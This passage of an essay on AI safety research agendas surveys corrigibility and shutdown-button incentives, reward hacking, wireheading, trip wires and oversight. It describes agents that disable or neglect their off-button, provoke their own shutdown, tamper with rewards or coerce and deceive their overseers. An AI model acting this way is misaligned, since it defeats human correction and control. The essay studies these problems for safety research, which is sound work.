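| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Leaves it alone |
| 20 | 11 | 9.5 | 19.5 | Provokes a press |

Once the compensation reaches 5, leaving the button alone is also worth 9.5, so the agent gains nothing by disabling it. But if the agent lost only 0.01 by disabling the button, the compensation would have to be at least 9.9. The less the agent loses by interfering, the more closely the designers have to match the compensation to the task's value. That value can also change. If the agent discovers that its task is worth 20 and the compensation stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19, while disabling it is worth 19.5, so the agent disables it again.

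The compensation therefore has to adjust to whatever the agent currently expects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether the person watching it sets off a charge that would destroy it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designers add a correction to the value of a shutdown, which depends on the agent's action a:

correction(a) = E[task value | no press, a] − E[shutdown value | press, a]

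E stands for expected value. The agent now expects the same value whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any value to change the odds of a press.

The agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the wire to the button is fraying and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 if it makes the repair and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire break. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any amount of utility, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. If it were writing software for construction machinery, it wouldn't spend an extra minute on making the cranes stop when somebody presses the button.

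The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. The correction would give the agent that 10 after tails as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

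Soares and colleagues think that better reasoning about what would happen if the agent acted differently might solve the coin problem. The same kind of reasoning is missing from the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are less hopeful about the wire. The agent neglects it because the compensation makes up for anything the agent would lose if a shutdown failed, and the whole method depends on that compensation.

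Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties would work. If the designers penalise deception, the agent still has a reason to look for deceptions that their definition missed. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Making the agent uncertain about its goals isn't enough either, since the designers may have made a mistake in the rule for resolving the uncertainty. For example, an agent built to find out what satisfies people might investigate which drugs do so most effectively, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

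None of the utility functions tried in *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) met all the paper's requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Soares et al. used the button as a model small enough to analyse and didn't expect anyone to fit one to a real machine. Even "shutdown" is hard to define for an agent halfway through putting up a building, because stopping every crane at once could hurt someone. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) has since argued that the danger of agents provoking their own shutdown is not so serious, and that an agent with access to its off-button would just press it.

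The arithmetic applies to any agent that compares expected values and can disable its button. Soares and colleagues note that programmers could simply stop the AI systems of the time and modify them as they liked. So in 2015 the result was a warning about a kind of machine that nobody had built and that researchers could study only in theory.

### The argument for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein thought research should start with theory on paper. They illustrated the limits of testing with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. A machine more intelligent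 than its designers would find many more solutions they didn't expect, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

They argue that to be justifiably confident in such a machine, its designers need a precise account of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why this particular machine solves it. The explanation has to wait until the machine exists, but researchers can work on the account beforehand. Without that account, an engineer can't tell whether a machine reasons reliably, because nobody has defined reliable reasoning.

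Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while the position on a chessboard does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible line of play to its end and works backwards to find the best move. No computer can do this for a full game, but an engineer whose program looks six moves ahead and then estimates who is winning can say what the program approximates, and therefore what would count as an error. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to provide a similar foundation for general intelligence.

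They accept that practice often comes before theory, and they worry that somebody could build a powerful machine without the theory. The usual way of reasoning about decisions goes wrong when a program plays against its copy, but it might be good enough for building a machine that outperforms people. They don't think its designers could then make it safe. They also argue against simply handing the problem to a capable AI. Delegating a task that people can't state precisely would be risky, and an AI with a reason to deceive them is a poor choice for research on deception.

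Soares and Fallenstein also quote Weld and Etzioni's warning, but they fear the opposite, that society will accept unsafe agents because someone wrongly believes they are safe.

Chess is a favourable example, however, because it has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. The real world has neither, which is why the open problems about diamonds and correlated choices exist. Researchers might also work out an ideal from which engineers learn little about the machines they build. Soares and Fallenstein admit that the work may be irrelevant, but argue that making no preparations would be riskier. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called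 "strong reservations" about the agenda.

### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI itself broadened its approach that year with a second agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out eight topics in the language of machine learning and discusses the earlier 2016 paper. When MIRI announced the agenda, it published a chart matching the topics in all three documents, some of them only roughly. The table follows that chart and adds corrigibility because Taylor and colleagues count it as part of their last topic.

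| Topic | Question | Closest in MIRI's 2014 agenda | Closest in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Can a system notice that its training data doesn't settle a case? | Ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change |
| Robust human imitation | Can it imitate people doing difficult work? | None | None |
| Informed oversight | Can it help an overseer to judge its work? | None | Scalable oversight |
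| Generalizable environmental goals | Can it pursue goals about the world and not just its sensor readings? | Realistic world-models | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Can it learn concepts that exclude odd cases? | None | None |
| Impact measures | Can it do its task with few side effects? | Domesticity | Avoiding negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | Can it stop when the result is good enough? | None | None |
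| Averting instrumental incentives | Can it lack the usual reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? | Corrigibility | None |

MIRI illustrates some of the differences with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and sees the family cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity notices that it doesn't know whether cats are food, and asks. A robot with conservative concepts assumes that they aren't, because wrongly excluding an ingredient is the safer mistake.

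Taylor and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity problem with a well-known parable. The US army trains a network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The story may not be true, but Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case from his own laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

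Active learning offers a partial answer. The learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far, including "American tanks look like this" and "American tanks appear in dim pictures". It then looks for a picture on which the rules disagree, such as an American tank in sunshine, and asks a person to label it. The label eliminates the brightness rule. But this works only if the correct rule is among those the learner considers, and existing methods usually assumed either a very simple set of rules or new pictures from the same source as the old ones. If the Soviets disguised their tanks in response to the system, the new pictures would no longer come from that source.

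The new agenda still called for very strong guarantees, for example that the system makes no significant mistakes after some period. Taylor and colleagues therefore found one existing method inadequate, even though it gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Their topics came from machine learning, but their standard of success was closer to the one in the 2015 priorities.

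They describe the 2016 paper as more concrete than their own, with a fair amount of overlap, and say that conversations with Christiano inspired some of their topics. They think the main difference is that they chose broader, less explored problems and spent less time on ways to extend existing research. MIRI also contrasted the 2016 paper with its own 2014 agenda, which begins with the problems that researchers understand least, since these probably need the most work and could change how people see the rest. Amodei and colleagues begin with long-term problems that already apply to current systems, because other AI researchers can most easily connect these to their own work.

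MIRI kept its old agenda alongside the new one and planned to divide its time about equally between them. It expected the new agenda to be more useful if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning. It expected the old agenda's usefulness to depend less on when or how advanced AI arrived. On MIRI's chart, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in successors have no counterpart in either of the newer documents.

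## The 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning

MIRI's first agenda focused on machines more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could study accidents without discussing such machines, and that starting from extreme scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They cite critics of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about such machines, who had made the same complaint. One of these critics, Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into a machine. Amodei and colleagues would probably have disagreed with Davis on this, since much of their paper is about how hard it is to give even a cleaning robot the right goal.

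### The argument from practical problems

An accident, in the 2016 paper, is unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective function, been careless about how the system learns, or made some other mistake in building it. If a burglar uses a drone to find empty houses, that isn't an accident in this sense, because the drone does what he wants. (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later argued that real incidents call for a broader framing.)

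In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei explained why he wrote the paper. He had worked on speech recognisers that were almost as good as people on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers, but terrible on accented or noisy speech. When he looked for research on failures like this, he found it scattered, with papers on one problem rarely mentioning the others. Much of it was also older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to focus on systems that people were already building or would build within a few years.

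Amodei called this difference "tactical". Someone working on an existing system can guess at a problem, test for it, find that the system has only part of it, and try again. He thought science in general had gained a great deal from this process, which requires an existing system to test.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, describing the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. Amodei and colleagues give three trends as reasons to expect this. The first is the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions affect what it sees next. Amodei mentioned that Google had recently used it to control the power in its data centres. The second is that agents and their environments are becoming more complex. A robot has more to knock over in a cluttered room than in an empty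 one, and a more complex agent may be better able to cheat on its reward. The third is increasing autonomy. If a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, someone reading the transcript can correct it, but a machine that runs a chemical plant may do damage before anybody can step in.

Amodei and colleagues also thought small accidents were worth preventing because they could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. The risk of larger accidents was harder to judge. Engineers had handled many of the safety problems of 2016 case by case, but Amodei and colleagues expected this to stop working once systems ran from start to finish without people.

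The argument depends on today's problems being smaller versions of future ones. Amodei believed they were, and said that side effects or reward hacking in an extremely powerful system would lead to the kind of scenario Bostrom describes. Taylor and colleagues agree that the problems grow, because a smarter system is better at finding loopholes in its training. But for the same reason, a remedy that works on a weak system might fail on a strong one. They therefore reject, as a long-term answer, any method that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy. Amodei and colleagues don't rule out such methods, and a few of their suggestions are of this kind.

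### Where the failure begins

Amodei and colleagues sort the five problems by the point in the design process where something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way through |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Covers a mess with something it can't see through |
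| The objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throws out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object |
| The system does harm while learning | Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The system meets unfamiliar data | Distributional shift | Uses factory-strength chemicals in an office |

A designer can apply the rule by asking whether more training would have helped. Suppose the robot has broken a vase. If its reward covers only the speed of cleaning, more practice will make it better at taking the same route, so the objective is at fault. If the reward penalises breakages, but the robot has never seen a glass vase and mistook this one for empty space, the objective is fine and the robot needs better data.

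The boundaries are less clear for the other two groups. Krakovna's summary for the Future of Life Institute, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), describes both as extrapolation, either from limited information about the objective or from limited training data. Taylor and colleagues go further and put part of scalable oversight under the same heading as distributional shift. A robot that has never had feedback about phones has gaps in both its knowledge of the objective and its training data, and the two are hard to tell apart.

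### Side effects

Suppose a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over to save even a second. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they would need others for scratched walls, shorted sockets and every other kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues would prefer a general penalty for side effects, which designers could reuse across tasks. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them.

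The simplest version penalises the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 point for every other object out of its original place. If three people each pull out a chair, the robot loses 3 points, which it can get back by pushing the chairs under the table again. The penalty applies equally to changes caused by the robot, other people or the passage of time, so the robot has a reason to resist them all.

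A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The chairs would have moved anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for them, but it still loses a point for breaking a vase. But it isn't always clear what counts as passive. If a robot carrying a heavy box stops using its motors, it drops the box. Designers could instead start from a policy they know is safe but slow, and look for improvements on it.

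These penalties also depend on how the designers describe the room. A running fan changes the room constantly if the description includes the position of every blade, but not at all if it records only that the fan is on.

Another idea is to keep the robot out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, it shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. This requires a measure of how much influence an agent has, and Amodei and colleagues consider an existing one named empowerment:

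empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's future actions and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits learned about one by seeing the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of N different states, its empowerment is log₂ N bits. Researchers usually reward agents for high empowerment, which can lead the agents to pick up keys and avoid walls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests penalising it instead.

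Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how much the outcome matters. If a robot can reach a switch that cuts off electricity to a million homes, the choice of whether to press it gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment. Being able to put a paper clip in any of 1,024 places on a desk would give it 10 bits, so the penalty for the paper clip would be ten times the penalty for the switch. If somebody in the room writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment reaches the maximum, even though the only effect is some ink on paper. The penalty can even cause damage, because the robot can reduce its empowerment by breaking a vase now, which removes the choice of whether to break it later.

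Amodei and colleagues still found it encouraging that such a simple formula captures a general idea of influence. They suggested learning the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also proposed that the agent could learn what other people want and avoid harming their interests, which would allow side effects that everybody likes. The researchers thought practical systems were still far from understanding people well enough for that.

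*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes an experiment in a toy environment where an agent has to move a block past obstacles such as vases, with no instruction to avoid them. The obstacles change every time, so the agent can't memorise a safe path. If a general penalty for side effects works there, researchers can try it in a real room, and eventually on a different task.

### Reward hacking

Side effects happen when the objective leaves out something people care about. In reward hacking, the agent scores highly on the objective in an easy way that defeats the objective's purpose. Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking.

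The agent may be unable to see whether it has reached its goal. If a cleaning robot has only a camera, for example, its designers might reward it for seeing no messes, and it can then earn the reward by not looking. A measure may also stop being useful once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well normally uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

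Feedback loops make a measure drift further and further from its purpose. Suppose a website shows its most popular advert in larger type, and each increase in size brings 20% more clicks. If one of two equally good adverts gets ahead by luck and the site enlarges it every day for ten days, that advert will end up with about six times as many clicks as the other (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and the site can no longer use clicks to judge which is more useful.

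Complexity is another source of reward hacking, because a complicated program has more bugs, and a more capable agent has more ways to find them. Players of *Super Mario World* have run arbitrary code from inside the game. Some rewards also depend on abstract concepts that a neural network has to learn, and small, deliberate changes to an input can fool the network. An agent that searches hard for high reward may find such inputs.

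Finally, the reward is part of the physical world. Even the score of a board game is stored in a sensor or circuit, and an agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with it, which is known as wireheading. Amodei and colleagues think wireheading may be especially hard to prevent. They worry most about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce that person.

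In 2016 such failures often did little harm. A company could notice a broken feedback loop in its advertising system, replace the system and lose only some revenue. But reinforcement-learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games, and an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop using it. Amodei and colleagues think these failures have common causes that make good objectives hard for anyone to write, and are not just individual designers' mistakes. They therefore think it is worth looking for remedies that address those causes.

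"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten preliminary approaches to preventing reward hacking. One is to make the reward function an agent too. It would search for situations that the first agent rates highly and a person rates poorly, so that designers could correct the reward before the first agent exploits it. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a "somewhat subtle" sense, than the agent it checks.

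Designers could also cap the reward. This would discourage the agent from gambling on an enormous, unlikely payoff, but it wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because the robot can reach the cap that way. The cap may also have to apply to the total reward, because an agent limited to 10 points per step can still collect 10,000 by exploiting a bug for a thousand steps.

To prevent the agent from influencing its own reward, the designers could train the reward function beforehand and then freeze it. This would stop the agent from corrupting it through feedback, but the designers would also be unable to correct any mistakes in it.

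A trip wire is a vulnerability that designers leave in the system on purpose. If the agent exploits it, they know something is wrong and stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do harm in a less obvious way. Another of their remedies, hiding from the agent how its reward works, also depends on the agent's ignorance. Taylor and colleagues would count this against both remedies.

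The proposed experiment uses a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions and comes from an earlier theoretical paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. A researcher can attach such a box to any reinforcement-learning environment, but Amodei and colleagues would prefer environments where the opportunity for distortion arises naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent can bend the light around itself. A successful agent would keep working on the external task in many environments of this kind.

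### Scalable oversight

The robot's true objective might be how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody will do that after every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, describes the gap between easily measured approximations and what people care about as an important source of accidents.

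A cleaning robot could ask about every object it finds, but Amodei told his interviewer that nobody would sell such a robot, because the owner might as well clean the office themselves. The robot has to learn from a few answers what people want to keep, and the distinctions can be subtle. Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

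Amodei and colleagues study this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in only a few of its episodes (attempts at the task) but must do well in all of them. The simplest method is to ignore the episodes without a visible reward. If an agent needs 1,000 episodes to learn a task when it always sees its reward, this method takes about 10,000 when the reward is visible in only 10% of episodes. The aim is to get close to 1,000 by also learning from the other 90%.

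When an agent sees its reward in only some episodes, one way to train it is to build a model that predicts the reward from what the agent observes, and use those predictions wherever the real reward is missing. The agent can also use the episodes without rewards to learn how its environment works, since it doesn't need a reward to learn that a full bucket spills when it tips over. It might also request the reward for the episodes it would learn most from.

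The cleaning robot could also discover its own signals that are quicker to check. After a few long inspections, it might learn that the user's answer to "Is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result, and then that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. Amodei and colleagues expect the robot to avoid sweeping dirt under a rug, because the user would look pleased while the real reward was low, making the user's reaction a worse guide to the reward. This assumes that the long inspections are thorough enough to find the dirt.

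In the first experiment, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart but sees its reward in only a random 10% of episodes. The researcher checks whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. Amodei and colleagues expected this to work because the reward is so simple. The next step is to try Atari games, where the agent would get a few direct rewards and otherwise rely on the score displayed on the screen. Researchers could make this harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would also test for reward hacking. After that, a person could supply the rewards for a more complex task, such as teaching a robot to walk.

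Amodei and colleagues also favored hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent gives broad orders to sub-agents and rewards them for carrying them out. Only the top-level agent would need the scarce human feedback. They noted that this repeats the safety problem on a smaller scale, because a sub-agent might earn its reward without serving the goals of the agent above it.

### Safe exploration

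An agent that is still learning has to try actions that don't look best, in case they are better than expected. A common method is to act at random a small part of the time. If a helicopter makes ten decisions a second and chooses 1% of them at random, it acts randomly about once every ten seconds. In a video game the agent loses a few points this way, but a real helicopter may crash, and then it can't learn anything more.

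Designers can often write a rule to prevent a danger they anticipate, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to list. Amodei and colleagues think agents should be able to avoid many dangers with only a little knowledge, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

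Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems. One line of work changes what the agent maximises. Suppose one manoeuvre always earns 10 points, while another earns 12 points 99% of the time and loses 100 points otherwise. The second averages 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88 points, so an ordinary agent prefers it. An agent that maximises its worst result chooses the first. Researchers had not yet tried these methods with deep neural networks.

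In *bounded exploration*, designers find a region where even the worst action does limited harm, and let the agent try anything inside it. For example, a hovering quadcopter's worst mistake might be to switch off its motors. If a rescue program needs two seconds to take over, the quadcopter falls about 20 metres and reaches about 20 metres per second. If the program can then slow it down as quickly as gravity sped it up, the quadcopter needs another 20 metres to stop. It can therefore try any action from a hover more than 40 metres up, with some margin for error.

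A *trusted policy* allows more freedom. The designers have a pilot program they trust and a model that predicts how the quadcopter will move. Before each risky action, they check whether the trusted program could recover from it, so the quadcopter can dive towards the ground as long as the program could pull it out in time. Both methods require some reliable knowledge of the environment before the agent starts, but an agent usually explores because that knowledge is incomplete. For example, the 40-metre limit is wrong if there is a tower underneath.

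A person could also approve each risky action, but the agent may take too many, or take them too quickly, for anyone to review. The agent would have to judge which actions are worth asking about and find something safe to do while it waits. So this remedy needs a solution to scalable oversight.

Amodei and colleagues propose an experiment with a set of toy environments containing many kinds of catastrophe, both physical and abstract, that follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already did some of this, but an agent might learn only the dangers particular to one simulation. The eventual goal is a single design that can learn to avoid catastrophes in every environment in the set.

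### Distributional shift

A system can also do harm after training if it encounters data unlike its training data. Amodei's example was Google's photo app, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He thought one cause was that most of the people in its training photographs were white. He said the app should have detected that the image was unfamiliar and chosen a label cautiously. Amodei and colleagues want systems to often perform well on new data, and to detect when they are performing badly.

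In their notation, p₀ is the distribution of the training data and p* is the distribution the system meets in use. Suppose engineers train a car's vision system on roads that are 99% dry and 1% wet, and then sell the car in a city where half the roads are wet. The system makes an error on 1% of dry roads and 20% of wet ones. Tests on roads like those in the training data would give an error rate of

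0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

but in the city the true rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

If the engineers know how common wet roads are in the city, they can correct their estimate without collecting labelled data there. They weight each test case x by p*(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times as common that sort of case is in use as in training. The weight is 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for a dry road and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a wet one. Out of 1,000 test cases, about 990 are dry and produce 9.9 errors on average, while 10 are wet and produce 2. The weighted total is 9.9 × 0.505 + 2 × 50 = 105 errors per 1,000, which is the correct rate of 10.5%.

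This estimate depends almost entirely on ten wet roads. If the system made one error on them instead of two, the estimate would be 5.5%, and with three errors it would be 15.5%. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it makes none, in which case the engineers would estimate 0.5% and think the car is safer in the city than in their tests. If the training data had no wet roads, the weight would be infinite. The method therefore becomes less reliable as p₀ and p* move further apart and the engineers need it more.

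It also requires the *covariate shift* assumption, that the right answer y for a given input x is the same in both places (p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)). If the system has to predict whether the car can stop in time, and the city's roads have oil on them that the camera can't see, the same picture will have a different right answer there. Nobody can check the assumption without labelled data from the city, so the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues regard this as a particular problem for safety.

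Other methods assume less. *Unsupervised risk estimation* only estimates how often a system is wrong, using data without labels, so no one has to know the right answers. For example, suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, make errors independently and are each wrong at the same rate e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 18% of cases and are right more often than not, then e is 10%. But two classifiers trained on the same dry roads may make the same mistakes on wet ones, and then they will agree when both are wrong.

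Once a system detects that it is in a situation it can't handle reliably, it has to respond somehow. It could ask a person, but there may be no time, and if its output is complex, it may not be clear which part to ask about. An agent that can act has more options, such as moving closer to someone it can't hear in a noisy room. Amodei and colleagues thought this was largely unexplored.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes testing a speech recogniser's confidence on noisy or accented speech, provided the system does not get worse on its original recordings. It adds that a single method that did the same for other tasks, such as recognising images or judging whether a review is positive, would be more convincing.

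### MIRI, verification and the appeal of a list of experiments

Amodei and colleagues place MIRI in a "futurist community" and acknowledge some shared topics, including wireheading and the fact that an agent is part of its environment. Much of the difference is in method. On wireheading, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define a goal in terms of the world instead of the agent's observations. Amodei and colleagues would put agents in environments with a delusion box and see which ones use it. They thought research on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical and that experiments might make it clearer and more relevant.

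Amodei and colleagues say that verification is often not feasible for machine learning, but they still suggest proving things about parts of a system, and perhaps building a small, highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest under control. They also want machine-learning systems to have contracts, as ordinary software does. In the terms of the 2015 priorities, a contract guarantees that the system's behaviour will satisfy ψ if the environment satisfies φ. For most learned systems, φ is the assumption that the data in use come from exactly the same distribution as the training data, which is difficult to check and rarely true. They want systems that work under a weaker φ that engineers can reason about more easily.

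"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments, mostly in toy environments, but reports no results from them. Amodei said he intended to follow up with papers on real systems, which he and others began to publish the next year. But a student could start on the cart-pole experiment straight away, and Amodei thought this was why the paper was so well received. According to him, even Oren Etzioni, who had publicly dismissed long-term fears about AI, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

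"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also welcomed by people with long-term fears about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it "very promising" in its newsletter. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, though he disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. Etzioni and MIRI didn't have to agree about superintelligence to think the proposed experiments were worth running.

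## What was kept, dropped and added from list to list

Etzioni and MIRI could both support experiments from a list of only five problems. That list left out much of what Russell and colleagues had asked people to study. Hendrycks and colleagues restored some of it in 2021, dividing the work into four areas. Robustness research helps models withstand attacks and unusual events, and monitoring research looks for hazards and finds out what a model can do. Alignment research tries to build models that pursue what people value. Systemic safety research uses machine learning to make the settings in which AI systems operate less dangerous, for example by defending the computers they run on.

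The table shows where each document covers each of 13 topics. "Related work" means that Amodei and colleagues mention the topic in their survey of other people's work but don't include it in their own five problems.

| Matter | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objectives | Validity | Side effects and reward hacking | Alignment, including "proxy gaming", their term for reward hacking |
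| Robustness | Unfamiliar situations under validity, attacks under security | Distributional shift and safe exploration | An area of its own |
| Oversight | Human control of vehicles and weapons | Scalable oversight | Monitoring, and checks on human approval under alignment |
| Shutdown | A topic under long-term control | A parenthesis under side effects | A sentence on self-preservation, under alignment |
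| Self-modification | Long-term verification | One remedy for reward hacking | None |
| Decision theory | Long-term validity | References to MIRI's work | None |
| Verification | A heading in both halves | One remedy for reward hacking, and related work | Certified robustness to attacks |
| Security | A heading in both halves | Related work | Robustness, monitoring and systemic safety |
| Misuse | Weapons under law and ethics, cyberattacks under security | Related work, as "abuse" | Monitoring and systemic safety |
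| Interpretability | None | Related work, as "transparency" | Monitoring, as hidden functionality |
| Economics | First short-term area | Related work, under policy | Background to alignment |
| Law | Second short-term area | No separate entry | A subject for models to learn |
| Institutions | Policy questions under law and ethics | Related work, under policy | Systemic safety |

A gap in the table is weak evidence that anyone thought the topic unimportant. Russell and colleagues warned that their list was incomplete, as did Hendrycks and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues promised only "a few" problems. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, is not among the 2016 paper's problems, although the paper cites two pieces by Olah under related work. Olah, who shared the lead authorship, obviously didn't think the subject was unimportant, since he had already published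 work on visualising what networks learn.

Decision theory was the topic most clearly dropped. Amodei and colleagues cite MIRI's work on it but propose none of their own, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't list it at all. Self-modification nearly disappears too. One 2016 remedy for reward hacking is to penalise an agent for planning to overwrite its reward function, much as a person who would enjoy a drug might still not want to become an addict. But neither the 2016 nor the 2021 list includes the question of how an agent could trust its successor. Both subjects belong to formal agent theory, so the common account is right about them.

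Verification had a smaller role in 2021 than in 2015. In the 2015 list, it was a heading in both halves and the main hope of a guarantee. The 2021 list suggests only that researchers improve the certificates that prove a network resists certain attacks. The meaning of "robust" also narrowed. Russell and colleagues used it for AI whose benefits are guaranteed, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for a model that keeps working when something unusual or hostile happens.

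### From validity to proxy gaming

Every list includes misspecified objectives, but under a different heading each time. Russell and colleagues used "validity" to cover both cases where the environment breaks the assumption φ and cases where the requirement ψ is wrong. Amodei and colleagues separated the two, listing broken assumptions about the data as distributional shift and wrong requirements as side effects and reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues kept roughly the same division, under the headings of robustness and alignment.

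The examples show that the similarity goes beyond the headings. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can clean it up again. Amodei and colleagues give almost the same example of reward hacking, a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and so creates more messes to clean.

Another example, the evolved circuit that turned itself into a radio, was kept but used to support a different view of what researchers should do next. Soares and Fallenstein had used it to argue that tests are a poor guide to what a clever system will do. Amodei and colleagues mention it as an instance of reward hacking, and a few pages later they ask for experiments that would provoke reward hacking and test remedies for it.

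Goodhart's law appears in all three documents, but with different meanings. Russell and colleagues expected "an effect similar to Goodhart's Law" when sophisticated agents manipulate or take over their own reward signals. Amodei and colleagues call that wireheading and list it separately. They use Goodhart's law for cases where nobody has tampered with the reward signal but the measure has stopped tracking the goal, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this second meaning. They illustrate it with a story about a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

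By 2021 there was also an example from a trained agent, which Amodei and Jack Clark had described in a 2016 OpenAI post. In a boat-racing game, the agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. Earlier in 2016, Amodei and colleagues had described research on reward hacking as mostly theoretical, although they knew of agents that exploited glitches in games. This part of the common account holds up well. Reward hacking stayed on the list, and the evidence for it came increasingly from experiments.

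In 2016 the fear was that an agent would coerce or harm the person who supplies its reward. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried in 2021 that an agent trained to win human approval would deceive that person, which needs no physical power and which a language model could do in text. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems of 2016, appears in the 2021 list mainly as part of this concern. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest systems that could check statements too difficult for people to check in a reasonable time, perhaps through an adversarial process that brings out the truth. They cite a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems, which Amodei and Christiano wrote with Geoffrey Irving.

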